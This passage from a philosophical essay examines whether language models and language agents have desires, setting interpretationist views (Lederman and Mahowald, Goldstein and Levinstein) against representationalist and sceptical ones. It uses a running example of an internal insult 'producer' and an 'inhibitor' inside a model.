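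Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, make a more cautious case based on interpretationism, the theory that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if its behaviour is well explained by supposing that it has them and is rational. Their evidence is that language models can use new names to refer to new things, which is easier to explain by a model's beliefs and desires than by the details of its implementation. They conclude only that anyone with some confidence in interpretationism should now be more confident that models have desires.

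*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) argues that several theories of mind imply that language agents, which combine a language model with parts such as a memory, can have beliefs and desires. Somebody wrote the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party into the initial description of one such agent, and the agent consults that goal when it plans. Agents of this kind also consider their goals when they decide whether to pay attention to something new. A habit of insulting people, left over from web text, isn't written into a description or consulted in planning, so the argument doesn't easily extend to it.

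Patrick Butlin replies in *The Agency in Language Agents* (abstract on PhilPeople) that it isn't obvious that language agents are agents at all, since they select their outputs by querying a language model. He also thinks that to have desires, a system must not only pursue goals but also use them in practical reasoning and have acquired an integrated set of them through learning. According to course slides from Sorbonne Université, the disagreement is about how rich a state's functional role must be for it to count as a genuine desire. An inhibitor that only lowers the scores of obscene words would fall far short of Butlin's standard.

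*The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* is even more sceptical. It denies that language models can plausibly have the kinds of intentions that would give their words meaning. If that is right, the obscenity in the running example isn't an insult in the full sense, let alone one the model wants to make.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein think that language models clearly represent the world, but they leave open whether models have stable dispositions to act. Coding agents break a task into parts, run tests and change course when a plan fails, and it is natural to describe this behaviour in terms of goals. But users set those goals, each session starts afresh, and a slight change to a prompt can greatly alter what a model does.

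Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two ways to defend the attribution of desires against this instability, and both affect whether suppression counts as conflict. The first is that every conversation creates a separate agent with its own desires. A producer active in one conversation and an inhibitor active in another would then belong to different agents, although a pair active on the same prompt could still belong to one. The second is that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, lies behind the changing behaviour. Politeness and insults could both serve that goal, since some users enjoy a rude reply. The model would then be unsure how to please the user without being conflicted about whether to do so.

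They also say that pretraining, fine-tuning, system prompts and users' instructions all shape an agent's behaviour at once, with no clear hierarchy of goals. If its apparent goals are a "patchwork of competing dispositional sources", they think the interpretationist case for attributing desires to it is weaker. Opposition inside a model is therefore problematic evidence for a motivational conflict, because the more a model's dispositions oppose one another, the less its behaviour looks like that of a rational agent, and on interpretationism only a rational agent has desires that could conflict. People can have conflicting desires about smoking because the rest of their behaviour is coherent enough to show that they have desires.

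Representationalists such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske look instead for internal states that play the right role. Goldstein and Levinstein expect the representationalists' question to be easier to settle, because researchers have complete access to a model's internals. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* gives four criteria for calling an internal state a belief. The state should be accurate, cohere with the model's other beliefs, occur uniformly across domains, and help to generate the output. Accuracy doesn't apply to desires, which are satisfied when the world comes to match them. Uniformity and use do apply. The same producer would have to cause insults in letters, dialogue and comments on code, and patching could test whether it does. But this wouldn't show that the producer is a desire, since a stutter also has an internal cause that operates in every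 conversation. Researchers would still need behavioural evidence, such as insults that take a new form when the usual words are unavailable.
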